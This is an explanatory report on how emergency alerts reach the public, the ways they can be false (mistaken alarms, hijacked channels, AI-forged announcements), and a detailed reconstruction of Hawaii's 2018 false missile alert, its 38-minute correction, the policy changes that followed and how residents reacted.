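# False Emergency Alerts, Hijacked Broadcasts and AI-Fabricated Official Announcements

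## How official warnings reach the public, and three ways they can be false

A false official warning is an untrue message that carries the authority of a government or trusted broadcaster. Some go out by mistake, as in January 2018, when Hawaii's emergency agency warned the whole state of a missile that did not exist. Others come from intruders who have taken over a transmitter or alert system. The third kind are forgeries that imitate an official and spread by phone call or social media, recently with AI-generated voices and faces. The best-known cases range from Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* to the 2026 hijacking of Brazil's phone alert system.

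Governments built their warning channels for speed. In the 1950s, American radio stations passed attack warnings along by telephone under a Cold War scheme called CONELRAD. Alerting all the stations and getting them off the air took about 20 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). An alert now takes seconds, whether it is true or false.

### One warning, from the keyboard to the phone

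Take an invented case. A tank at a chemical plant leaks, and the county emergency office wants everyone within two miles to stay indoors.

The county office is an alert originator, an agency authorised to send public warnings. (The Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA, calls such an agency an "alerting authority" and uses "alert originator" for the official at the keyboard.) Long before the leak, the office bought compatible software and signed an agreement with FEMA, which sent back a digital certificate. A state official then approved the office's application to alert the public. Staff also have to stay in practice, because under the rules in FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*, an office that misses three monthly demonstrations in a row loses access to the live system.

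To issue a warning, an official opens the software, picks a code for the type of emergency, marks the area on a map and writes the message. The message checklist in FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS) Process Map Playbook* (2023) includes the source, the danger, the place, what people should do and when the threat should end. For phones, the official writes one version of at most 90 characters and another of at most 360. The broadcast version can have up to 1,800 characters and a recording of up to two minutes.

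The message then goes to IPAWS, the federal gateway that FEMA runs, which checks that it came from an authorised agency and follows the standard format for alerts. The first check uses a digital signature. *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and phone networks, explains how the signature works. The sender's software reduces the message to a short "fingerprint" and encrypts it with a private key that only the sender holds. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the fingerprint and compare it with the message. If the two match, the message came from the holder of the private key and nobody altered it on the way.

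The signature is good evidence of which agency sent an alert, but it doesn't show that the alert is true. Hawaii's false missile alert came from an authorised agency, so the signature gave no grounds for blocking it at the gateway. The Congressional Research Service notes that credentials for sending alerts go to a whole agency or jurisdiction, so IPAWS can tell that a county office sent a message but not which employee did.

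The warning takes two main routes from the gateway. The first is the Emergency Alert System (EAS), which interrupts radio and television. IPAWS signs the alert with its own key and posts it on a feed that stations monitor. Equipment at each station checks the signature and the emergency code before the alert airs. Stations must carry a message from the President but can choose whether to carry a county's chemical warning. Most do carry such warnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026).

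EAS also has an older way of moving alerts, with much weaker checks. Stations listen to one another's broadcasts, pick up audio tones that encode the type of emergency and the area, and repeat the alert for the next station in a daisy chain. These tones carry no signature, so a false alert from one station can spread to others. On the internet route, stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature, but the rules still let them air one with no signature. In June 2026 the FCC proposed to close that gap. The change looks easy to make, since only 23 of 20,682 participating broadcasters and cable operators reported trouble with signatures in the 2023 national test.

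Fixing the daisy chain would be harder. A signature encoded as sound would add 8.6 seconds by one estimate, and every station in the chain would have to sign the alert again before passing it on. But the FCC has kept the old relay because it still works when the internet and phone networks fail.

Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) carry official warnings to phones. IPAWS sends the county's message to participating mobile carriers, which work out which towers cover the marked area, and those towers broadcast it. On current networks the alert must reach the entire target area and extend no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it. Technical advisers to the FCC warned in 2016 that someone could send a false alert by imitating a tower. In 2026 the FCC declined to impose new security rules on WEA, reasoning that nobody had reported a successful attack of the kinds the advisers described. That record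 covers only the United States. The same year, hijackers reached the public through Brazil's system, which uses the same broadcast method.

### What the person holding the phone can check

Phone alerts work differently from text messages, though many people confuse the two, and the difference matters for forgery. An SMS goes to a particular number. The GSMA's *Mobile Network Public Warning Systems and the Rise of Cell-Broadcast* (2013), published by the mobile operators' trade body, points out that an SMS can come from almost anywhere and that the recipient has trouble verifying who sent it. WEA generally uses cell broadcast, which sends one message to every phone within range of chosen masts and which only authorised senders are supposed to be able to use. *Are these emergency alerts sent as a text message?*, from Canada's public alerting service, Alert Ready, compares cell broadcast to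 radio, since anyone in range with a suitable receiver picks up the signal. The sender needs no list of numbers, and congestion does not slow the message because cell broadcast has its own part of the network.

A forger can send a fake government text fairly easily, but a fake cell broadcast requires access to the alert system or an illegal transmitter. Some authorities send real warnings by location-based SMS, which ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, describes as an alternative to cell broadcast. In those places, real and forged warnings arrive in the same inbox.

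A WEA message arrives with a harsh tone and a distinctive vibration. Federal rules reserve both for alerts, according to the *WEA Fact Sheet* that Matagorda County, Texas, provides for residents. *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, a study of simulated phone warnings, calls such alerts "purposively intrusive". The sound gets attention partly because it is loud and partly because people hear it only with alerts. A 2025 FCC rule, *Wireless Emergency Alerts; Emergency Alert System*, lets senders choose a silent alert, which should help to keep the tone rare.

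Every alert also has a fixed layout, with a standard heading and a short text in a familiar order, and small details of that layout affect trust. In one experiment that the Congressional Research Service describes, participants found a message headed "national alert" more trustworthy than one headed "presidential alert".

None of this lets recipients verify an alert. The phone displays a heading and some text, with no signature to inspect and no number to call unless the sender included one. Recipients also can't reply to ask if the alert is real. IPAWS publishes a feed of signed alerts, but it serves companies that have an agreement with FEMA, and few members of the public will ever see it. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress direct the FCC to build a way to validate alerts into the alerts themselves.

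So people check in the ways left to them, such as looking out of the window, switching on the television or ringing a relative. Researchers call this milling, which means looking for confirmation from other people and sources before acting on a warning. The sociologists Turner and Killian described it as a feature of crowds, and Dennis Mileti later applied it to disasters, according to PreventionWeb, a UN site on disaster risk. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *This Is Not a Drill* (2019), Senator Brian Schatz said he was at home in Honolulu when the missile alert arrived, and dozens of people texted him screenshots of it to ask what was going on.

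Emergency managers mostly treat milling, the search for confirmation before acting, as a problem because it uses up time people need to take shelter. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) lists it among the causes of the delay between receiving a warning and acting on it. Longer messages seem to help. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that they made people less inclined to search for confirmation than shorter ones did.

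It is less clear how much the warning itself prompts this searching. In *A Walk in the Park?*, an experiment with weather warnings in a virtual city, participants who received a warning were no more inclined to look for information than those who did not, but anxious participants were more inclined to. However, a simulated storm is a mild threat, and a missile warning would presumably make almost anyone anxious.

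Milling, or checking with others before acting, delays the response to a real warning, but it is nearly the only defence recipients have against a false one. Real warnings that persuade people to act at once save lives, but a false message that does the same causes the most damage. Improvements to real warnings may therefore make convincing false ones more dangerous.

### False alarms, hijacked channels and counterfeit announcements

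False messages differ in who sent them and by what route, and those two facts decide which safeguards apply.

A **false alarm** is a warning that the responsible authority sends about a danger that does not exist. Hawaii's missile alert is the standard example. Authentication does not prevent false alarms, because the sender is genuine. Having a second person check the message before it is sent can help, and the Hawaii agency introduced a two-person rule afterwards.

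A **hijacked channel** is a genuine alert system, transmitter, website or account controlled by someone with no right to use it. According to the FCC, intruders took control of equipment at several US radio stations in 2025 and broadcast alert tones along with a racist song. A digital signature can expose a false alert that enters between the gateway and the station, but not one from an intruder who has an authorised agency's credentials or who controls the station's output after the signature is checked.

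A **counterfeit announcement** is a forged message that imitates an official source but is sent by ordinary means. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The forger needs no access to IPAWS or to any station, so the safeguards on official channels don't apply. A counterfeit usually doesn't carry the reserved tone or reach every nearby phone at once, so it has to rely on looking or sounding authentic.

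AI has made it much easier to fake announcements that look and sound official. A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Voice-cloning software learns general speech patterns from many speakers, then needs only a short recording of one person to read any typed sentence in that person's voice. Politicians and emergency officials are easy targets because hours of their speech are already public.

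Some video tools put one person's face on another's body. Others redraw the mouth in real footage to fit new words, which suits a forged speech from behind a desk because little else moves. Newer systems need no footage. For example, Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, generates short clips from a written description, with matching speech and background sound.

A deepfake is a kind of content, so it can travel by any route. The fake address by Vladimir Putin that Russian border regions heard in 2023 was a deepfake on a hijacked channel. Official alerts are also vulnerable because many include a spoken message. In *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), the published version of its proposal on signatures, the FCC asks whether an attacker could still manipulate the audio of a daisy-chain alert even if stations could authenticate the coded tones in front of it. If so,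 an alert with a valid signature could still contain a fake voice message.

### Two ways to time a correction

How much harm a false message does depends heavily on how long people go on believing it. Accounts of the same incident often give different figures for this, because they stop the clock at different moments. The first denial is the first statement by an identifiable authority that the message is false. A same-channel correction is one sent by the route that carried the false message, so that it reaches the same people. An invented false alarm shows how far apart the two can be:

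| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Phones across a county show an alert: a dam has failed, leave now. |
| 9:04 | Staff at the emergency office learn that the dam is intact. |
| 9:11 | The county sheriff posts on social media that the alert is false. |
| 9:20 | Local radio reads out the sheriff's post. |
| 9:34 | A second alert, with the same tone, tells the same phones that there is no danger. |

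The correction time is 11 minutes to the first denial and 34 minutes to the correction on the same channel. The discovery at 9:04 does not count because nobody outside the office knows of it. The radio bulletin brings the denial to more people but changes neither figure. A driver who follows neither the sheriff nor the radio receives no correction for the full 34 minutes. In Hawaii the two figures were 12 and 38 minutes, according to the timeline in the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* (2018).

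A counterfeit announcement often has only the first of these times. The county can send a second alert to phones that received a mistaken one, but it cannot call back the people who got a forged call, because only the forger knows which numbers were called. Officials have to publish a denial and hope it reaches the same people.

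## How Hawaii's missile alert was sent and withdrawn, 2018

On 13 January 2018, an officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false missile alert with a few clicks. Withdrawing it required a series of decisions that nobody had prepared for, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, although it had the means to do so. State and FCC investigators later reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute.

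### A drill at the change of shift

During the tensions with North Korea in 2017, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began a campaign to prepare the state for a missile attack. According to its *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018), a missile would arrive in about 20 minutes. Roughly five of those would pass before U.S. Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for telling the state, could call, leaving the public 12 to 15 minutes.

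The agency had run 26 missile drills before 13 January, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Man Says He's Devastated About Sending Missile Alert* (2018). Brigadier General Kenneth Hara, whom the governor appointed to review the state's emergency system, found that the agency had started drilling before it finished its plan for an attack. Hara's *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (2018) also identified the lack of a procedure for deciding when to send an all-clear or a false-alarm message.

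During drills, a supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretending to be Pacific Command, and the officers worked through a checklist that ended with a test message meant to go no further than the IPAWS gateway. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation of the FCC's preliminary findings, said that Hawaii's emergency management agency regularly ran these drills without notice. Other emergency agencies told the FCC that they usually scheduled theirs.

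The midnight shift completed a drill early that morning without trouble. Its supervisor then decided to run another at the 8:00 shift change, when officers would find it hard to respond, so that they would learn from it. The supervisor told the incoming day supervisor about it only minutes beforehand, by word of mouth. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing officers and so was not in the watch centre when it began.

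At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the watch centre and played a recording. It opened with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the drill script required, but then departed from the script by giving the broadcast text for a real attack, including the sentence "This is not a drill". It ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" again.

The officer at the alert terminal later said he heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 he opened a drop-down menu that listed live and test alerts together and chose the live missile alert. He clicked yes at the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" A minute later his own phone sounded the alert tone, the first sign to the people in the room that the warning had reached the public.

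The rest of the system worked as designed. The four national carriers in Hawaii and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to a Senate committee (McGinnis, 2018). Carriers and stations have no discretion to question whether an official alert is a mistake, so nobody else could stop it after that click. The state's outdoor sirens stayed silent, which might have been a clue that the alert was false, but some military bases sounded their own.

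### The wrong button, or the wrong belief

On the day of the alert, the agency blamed human error during a routine internal test. That week, the Congressional Research Service repeated the agency's explanation that a team member had mistakenly issued an actual alert instead of a test alert. But on 30 January the FCC reported in its preliminary findings that the officer had sent the actual alert intentionally because he thought a missile was coming.

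He told reporters the same thing in early February, on condition of anonymity because he had received threats. He said he had been "100 percent sure" that the attack was real and had done what his training required. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Button pusher' feels 'pretty guilty, devastated' over false missile alert*, he blamed a colleague for picking up a phone receiver and interrupting the loudspeaker. In Civil Beat's slightly different version, the colleague who answered did not put the call on speaker straight away. That would explain why he missed the opening words, but not why he missed the closing ones.

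The state's internal investigation, led by retired Brigadier General Bruce Oliveira, found him much less credible. Every other member of the warning staff clearly heard "exercise" at both the beginning and the end of the message, according to passages of Oliveira's report reproduced in *False Alert Fallout* (Corrigan and Bracken, 2018). Colleagues said he had performed poorly for ten years and had mistaken a drill for a real event at least twice before. According to the report, once the mistake was plain, he sat at the terminal looking confused and did not respond when a colleague told him to send the cancellation, so another officer took his mouse and sent it.

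The officer disputed nearly all of this. He said nobody had counselled him about his performance, he filled in as a supervisor at least once a week, and everyone in the room had helped to correct the mistake. The FCC said he had refused an interview, but he said he had been on sick leave when its investigators came. Oliveira told reporters that a supervisor had recited the message. The officer remembered an unfamiliar recorded voice, and the FCC also found that the supervisor had played a recording.

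In January the FCC said it could not fully judge whether the employee was telling the truth about his belief, though it noted that he had correctly remembered the stray sentence. Its final report in April found that he "believed that the missile threat was real", according to extracts in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, and that the main human error was his failure to hear or understand that the message was an exercise.

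The two explanations call for different safeguards. The software was poor. Live and test alerts shared one interface and one login, and the confirmation question was the same for both. Other agencies' software often puts live alerts behind a separate login or marks test screens with colours or watermarks. Such features help an officer who means to send a test, but they would probably not have stopped one who believed he had minutes to save people's lives. A second person might have stopped him, since everyone else in the room knew it was a drill, and McGinnis testified that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert.

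The agency fired the officer on 26 January. Its administrator, Vern Miyagi, and its executive officer both resigned, and another employee faced suspension without pay. The officer's lawyer called him a scapegoat. Oliveira's report found that weak management controls and badly designed software had also contributed to the false alert.

### Why 13 minutes became 38

The table adds two denials, both at 8:19, to the FCC's timeline. The Congressional Research Service recorded one, and the other comes from the state investigation's timeline, which Gant News published. The state's times sometimes differ from the FCC's by a minute or more.

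| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert goes out. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells Governor David Ige that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | The director and Pacific Command agree that there has been no launch. |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel the alert. |
| 8:19 | Representative Tulsi Gabbard posts "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter, and a television newsroom, Hawaii News Now, sends a denial through its app. |
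| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no missile threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the agency's post. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a second alert. |
| 8:30 | Staff reach FEMA by phone. |
| 8:31 | A manager logs in to write the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out by EAS and WEA. |

The first denial came 12 minutes after the alert, from Tulsi Gabbard, a member of Congress who had checked with the Hawaii National Guard. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency posted its own denial a minute later, and the FCC counts that post, at 13 minutes, as the first authoritative announcement. The agency had estimated that a real missile would land 12 to 15 minutes after a warning, so both denials appeared at about the time of the expected impact. The correction reached people's phones more than 20 minutes later.

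The cancellation at 8:12 instructed phone and broadcast equipment to stop repeating the alert, so people who switched on a phone or got off a plane after that did not receive it. It did not remove the 8:07 warning from screens that already showed it, and it sent no all-clear.

The remaining delay falls into three parts. The first and longest is the 20 minutes between the alert and the meeting about a second one. During that time, staff told the counties, the police and broadcasters that the alarm was false, and they answered many calls. But the missile checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, so nobody was assigned to send a second alert, the one message that would have reached everyone. The checklist also had no step for telling the agency's press officer. By the state's timeline, the press office first learned at 8:18 that the alert was false, from a colleague who suggested that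 it start posting on social media.

Overloaded phone lines made things worse, but the evidence suggests that they explain little of the 38 minutes. Hara reported that key officials could not reach one another because the mobile networks were saturated. The agency's website took more than 40,000 hits in the first three minutes and crashed about five minutes later. The FCC's final report found that the surge of calls overwhelmed the agency's small staff, but it did not find that congestion stopped them from contacting state and local authorities or FEMA. NPSTC, a federation of public safety communications groups, adds in *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) that staff had access to government services that give emergency calls priority on busy networks, but none reported using them.

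Governor Ige's delay became the best-known detail of the morning. He knew by 8:09 that the alert was false but did not share the agency's post until 8:24 because, he said, he did not know his Twitter password. An earlier post would have helped some people, but the correction would still have gone out at 8:45. Hara noted that many people wrongly believe elected officials are primarily responsible for warning the public, a task state law gives to the agency's own warning centre.

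The second part of the delay, from 8:27 to 8:31, occurred because staff were unsure which alert code to use. The original alert's code, Civil Danger Warning, seemed wrong for announcing that there was no danger. Staff settled on a Civil Emergency Message and called FEMA to check. They got through on the second attempt, and everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. FEMA later said that Hawaii had never needed its approval to retract an alert, but the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's same-day account (2018) describes the correction as sent "after getting authorization" from FEMA's alert programme. Nobody seems to have told the staff in advance that they could make the decision themselves.

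That left 14 minutes between logging in and sending. The manager worked remotely and had no stored message to start from. According to Hara's report, staff had to create an event code during the confusion, presumably in the agency's own software, since the Civil Emergency Message already existed nationally. The two short sentences that eventually reached phones told people that the alert was false and that there was no missile threat or danger to the state. Three days later, Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, sent a false missile alert and corrected it within minutes.

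The FCC concluded in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) that neither the false alert nor the 38-minute delay would have occurred if Hawaii had put reasonable safeguards in place.

### The fixes inside the agency

The agency announced a two-person rule on the day of the alert, covering both tests and real missile warnings. Hara found that some shifts, but not all, had already worked that way. The software let one person send an alert alone. At the end of January, Wiley reported that two officers would each have to sign in with their own credentials and validate every alert and test. Hara's progress table of 18 February listed the software feature needed to enforce this as 50% complete. Until the vendor finished it, the rule depended on staff following it under pressure.

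On 13 January the agency said it had set up a cancellation command that staff could trigger within seconds. The command would have saved only a few minutes, and a cancellation does not reach people who already have the alert. The more useful change came later that month, when the agency stored a correction template for both EAS and WEA. With that template and an event code settled in advance, staff could have skipped most of the work they did between 8:27 and 8:45. The FCC later advised every alerting agency to write a procedure for false alerts that includes sending a correction over the same systems that carried the mistake.

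Hawaii suspended all missile drills, and the agency decided that supervisors must have advance notice of any future ones. The FCC's final report recommended that agencies practise in a closed environment such as FEMA's test laboratory, limit who can alter a drill message and think carefully before running drills without notice. It also advised dropping "This is not a drill" from drills. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*, the report noted that the phrase had a "regrettable resonance" in Hawaii, where it was part of the warning about the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

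Hara's table, which gives the state's own estimates from early 2018, shows that the agency finished the procedural changes first. Within five weeks it had updated its missile checklist, added the step for notifying the press officer and established secure communication with Pacific Command. Training and certification for warning staff were 75% complete, and a simple website that could survive a surge of visitors was half done. Work on giving key officials priority phone access was 5% complete, and work on a separate computer for drills had not started.

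The FCC's recommendations to other agencies were not binding. The FCC planned to promote them through a webinar with FEMA and a meeting of emergency managers, broadcasters and phone companies.

### What Congress and the FCC changed

Hawaii's members of Congress wanted to take missile warnings away from the states. Representative Colleen Hanabusa argued that the public had lost confidence in the state's system but would believe an alert from Pacific Command. Senator Schatz's ALERT Act, which would have given the federal government primary responsibility, passed the Senate in June 2018, Maui Now reported. Congress passed a law with the same principle in December 2019. Since April 2020, the federal government has had primary authority to warn the public of a missile launched against a state, although the law allows for delegation (U.S. Code, 2020). The law also had FEMA draw up requirements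 for alerting agencies, and new agreements between FEMA and state, tribal or local governments must meet them.

This change addresses what went wrong in 2018 better than most would. The military knew almost at once that there was no missile, while the agency that could alert the public misunderstood its own drill. Bringing missile detection and public alerting closer together removes one link where a message can be misheard. It does not improve the many other kinds of warning that state and county offices still send.

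Schatz also wrote the Reliable Emergency Alert Distribution Improvement (READI) Act. It became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto, according to Radio World. *Schatz Legislation To Improve The Way The Public Receives Emergency Alerts*, a release from the senator's office, lists the Act's main terms. Phone users can no longer opt out of certain federal alerts, including missile alerts. Broadcasters must repeat active alerts from the President or FEMA. The FCC must examine whether streaming services could carry warnings, encourage states to keep their alert plans up to date, and set up a reporting system for false alerts.

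Only the last of these deals directly with mistakes. Schatz presented the Act largely as a response to the people in Hawaii who never got the missile alert, and much of it aims to get warnings to more people. Hawaii's broadcasters made a similar change. Some stations had not relayed the 2018 alert because their equipment was not set to forward it automatically, and McGinnis testified that such messages would go out automatically in future. Both measures are sensible for a real attack, but they also mean that a false federal missile alert would now reach more people than Hawaii's did.

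The reporting rules came in two stages. In July 2018 the FCC's *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2018) required broadcasters and cable operators to email the commission within 24 hours of discovering that they had transmitted a false alert. A station that does not know the alert was false has no duty to report it. Some companies had objected that they often could not tell, which is a fair point, since Hawaii's stations had received a properly authorised message.

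The same order let alerting agencies run up to two public exercises a year with real event codes, without asking for a waiver each time. They must tell the public beforehand that there is no emergency and, where the technology allows, say in the message that it is a test. The FCC cited Hawaii as a reason to make practice easier. But Hawaii's officers had practised often, and the false alert came from a badly run drill, so the conditions on tests probably matter more here than the extra practice.

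After the READI Act, the FCC adopted rules for governments on 17 June 2021, and they took effect on 6 June 2022, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Compliance Dates* (2022). In the notice, some of the new rules "require" action by states, but the two on false alerts are for "facilitating" reports by government entities. This wording suggests that an agency that sends a false alarm can choose whether to report it. If so, only the stations that relay the alarm have a duty to report it.

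In August 2025 the FCC began to re-examine both alert systems, as PolicyRisk's *FCC Revamps Emergency Alerts for Smarter, Faster Warnings* (2025) describes. The order that followed in June 2026 mainly affects broadcasters by setting cybersecurity requirements for EAS equipment, according to Baich's *FCC Advances Modernization of the Emergency Alert System* (2026). Those requirements are aimed at intruders and would not have stopped the Hawaii alert, which an authorised officer sent from his own terminal.

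Some proposals issued with that order come closer to what Hawaii asked for. Hara had recommended longer messages and a logo or other mark to show that an alert came from a credible source. The FCC (2026) proposes to retire the 90-character version of phone alerts and to require symbols that match the type of emergency. These symbols would not show who sent the alert. The commission took comments on the proposals until 31 August 2026.

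## How people in Hawaii reacted

Twelve days after Hawaii's false missile alert, Lisa Fowlkes, who headed the FCC's public safety bureau, told the Senate Commerce Committee that it had "resulted in widespread panic". McGinnis used the same words to senators in April. MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) had already used a stronger phrase, "doomsday panic".

Researchers who surveyed and interviewed residents and read their tweets found a great deal of fear but little sign of panic, which disaster researchers define as running or fighting for safety without thought or regard for others. Terrified people can still fetch their children and call their parents. Officials who confuse fear with panic may hold back a warning to prevent a stampede that would never have happened.

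### What people did first

People's phones showed an instruction to seek immediate shelter. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed people about what they did next. They recruited volunteers through social media and email, asked both fixed and open-ended questions, and sorted the written answers by theme. Most respondents did not shelter immediately but first looked for more information from major news outlets and on social media, according to *Don't panic*, a summary from DeYoung's university, the University of Georgia. The summary gives no percentages for those who sheltered, searched or did nothing. Harlow, in *Study Highlights Residents Reactions to False Missile Alert*, adds that people also checked with family and friends.

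This was milling, which experiments can study only with simulated threats. People in Hawaii did it while they believed, or half believed, that a missile was minutes away.

A second study, *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018), seems at first to contradict the survey. It used online news interviews with 207 people who had received the warning, of whom 136, about two-thirds, had taken some protective action. The table lists the most common actions and also includes the people who did nothing. Some people appear in more than one row.

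| What people told journalists they did | Number out of 207 |
|---|---|
| Tried to shelter in the building they were in | 43 |
| Called or texted others to alert them | 23 |
| Called or texted others to express their feelings | 22 |
| Packed emergency items | 17 |
| Gathered family members | 16 |
| Tried to leave a building to shelter elsewhere | 15 |
| Left an open space to find shelter | 12 |
| Took no action | 16 |

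The findings conflict less than they appear to. Gissing and Avci counted phone calls and packing as protective action, and the three rows about shelter total only 70 people, a third of the sample. The Georgia finding also concerns immediate shelter, while accounts given to journalists could cover all 38 minutes. Someone who turned on the television, called a sister and then hid in the bathroom would fit both studies.

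The samples are also biased in opposite directions. Journalists look for dramatic stories, which favours people who ran or hid. A survey that recruits through social media favours people who check social media. Gissing and Avci estimated that 64 people may not have tried to verify the alert, but nobody had asked them a standard question about verification, so some may have checked without mentioning it.

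The National Academies list reuniting with loved ones and milling (seeking information and conferring with others before acting) among the factors that affect how soon people act on a warning. The people in Hawaii who gathered their families first were responding as people ordinarily do.

Others hesitated because they did not know where to go. Jennifer Trivedi, of the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center, arrived two days after the alert and interviewed residents and tourists. People asked her where they should have sheltered, whether public fallout shelters existed and whether parents should collect children from school. The television and radio message, which ScienceAlert reprints, advised people indoors to stay there, well away from windows, and drivers to pull over and get into a building or lie on the floor. The phone message did not include this advice. Some people who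 seemed to be checking whether the alert was true may therefore have been looking for instructions, and a longer phone message might have shortened their search.

### What checking turned up

For the first 12 minutes, nobody publicly denied the alert. People who checked television or radio could find the same warning there, because broadcasters had relayed it. That would have looked like independent confirmation, although one officer had triggered both messages with a single click.

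Thousands of people called 911, and many got no answer. Honolulu's police chief, Susan Ballard, said that day that about 2,500 of more than 5,000 calls had not gone through, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Honolulu's 911 system overwhelmed during panic*. In Honolulu Civil Beat's *False Missile Threat Mistakenly Triggered As Part Of Internal Drill* (2018), she put the total above 5,500, with around 3,000 answered and about 1,900 dropped. By these counts, between a third and a half of the calls failed.

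The police later released 24 recordings of 911 calls as a representative sample. iNFOnews' *Confusion, relief, anger in 911 calls during missile scare* quotes callers who asked "Is a missile coming?" and "Is there even a shelter here on the island?" At first the operators knew no more than the callers and told them to turn on CNN, according to Governing's *During False Nuclear Missile Alert, 911 Told Callers to Watch CNN*. But according to Honolulu Civil Beat's timeline, the Honolulu police learned of the false alarm at 8:10, nine minutes before the first public denial. For a while, 911 was probably one of the few places where an ordinary person could learn that the alarm was false, if the call went through.

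Other people listened for sirens. Sixteen people in Gissing and Avci's sample did so, and four took no action because they heard none and concluded that the alert was false. They were right, but sirens can fail, so silence was weak evidence. Posts on Twitter made it even harder to know whether sirens had sounded. One user wrote that "we all got emergency sirens on our phones", meaning the alert tone. Another posted "Sirens going off in Hawaii", which could have meant either the tone or outdoor sirens.

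Both tweets appear as examples in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (2019), a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) study by Murthy, Krishna and colleagues. They collected 127,125 tweets from the 38 minutes before the official correction and the 38 minutes after it, searching for tweets that mentioned both "missile" and "Hawaii", or any of six words such as "shelter" and "alarm". After excluding 69,151 retweets and 43,444 quote tweets, they sorted the remaining 14,530 original tweets into themes. Of these, 5,880 were posted before the correction and 8,650 after it.

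In the first period, people took in the news, passed it on, expressed shock or fear, and tried to check whether the alert was real. One asked, "Is this missile threat real?" and another asked where the news coverage was. In the second period, people kept sharing information and emotion, but three new themes appeared. They blamed the authorities, particularly for the slow correction, and complained that they had not known how to shelter. Some also mistrusted the warning system and asked how they could believe the next alert.

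The CDC study is good evidence that people used Twitter to check the alert, but it doesn't show how many did, because Murthy and colleagues published no count for each theme. It also doesn't separate people in Hawaii from everyone else. They describe no limit on location, and one of their examples begins "Can you imagine waking up to an alert", which sounds like it came from someone who hadn't received the alert. They also acknowledge that they may have misread the tone or sincerity of some tweets. The data leave out anyone who was too busy finding a child or a windowless room to post.

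People also learned from social media that the alert was false. Of the people in Gissing and Avci's sample who mentioned how they found out, 21 named social media and 12 named an official text. In DeYoung's survey, 16% of respondents had seen and shared Tulsi Gabbard's tweet, the first public denial. DeYoung argued that the denial spread well beyond Twitter because its users told the people around them.

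Roxane Cohen Silver, a psychologist who studied tweets from the islands, said in a UC Irvine release (2019) that some people did not know whether to believe the corrective tweets. They had reason to doubt the tweets, because the false warning had come through the official system with a tone reserved for such alerts, while the denial was a post on a site where anyone could write anything. Many people, including some who saw the first denial promptly, therefore remained afraid for longer than the 12 minutes it took to appear.

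### Fear without much disorder

Officials reported little sign of the crashes, crushes and deserted posts that would be expected if large numbers of people had panicked in the behavioural sense. Honolulu's mayor, Kirk Caldwell, said that day that no injuries or accidents appeared to be related to the alert. The only damage he had heard of was to a golf cart, whose driver, according to the police chief, had left the course and driven through the streets to shelter at a hospital. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported that police on Hawaii Island took 1,119 calls about the warning and that dozens of people came to police stations for shelter, but that patrol officers reported no major incidents. Honolulu's fire chief, Manuel Neves, told reporters that "everybody stood their post".

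Neves also said that two fire trucks heading to medical emergencies turned back to their stations after the alert, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. This could have seriously harmed patients. The crews were presumably following the instruction to take shelter, so the danger came from people obeying the false message in an orderly way.

Much of what the press called panic was an attempt to follow the alert's instructions. MPR News described students running to buildings and drivers sheltering in a tunnel. ScienceAlert wrote that "mass panic ensued" and gave as examples parents who pushed their children into storm drains and people who sat together in bathtubs. The parents' choice was desperate, but they were still trying to protect their children. Medical Xpress' *Panicked Hawaiians swarmed social media during nuke attack false alarm* (2019) describes people using Twitter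 to share information and learn more about the crisis.

ScienceAlert also mentions a man who had a heart attack on a beach while he waited for the missile. Fear caused by the alert may have triggered it.

People's own descriptions also suggest that panic was uncommon. In Gissing and Avci's sample, 51 people described themselves as fearful, 21 as panicked and 13 as calm. Those 21 were only one in ten of a sample that probably favoured dramatic stories, and they may have meant that they felt panic, not that they acted on it. Trivedi found that many people had been frightened but that confusion was the most common reaction. She said "almost no one used the word panic", and she was somewhat surprised by how calm they were.

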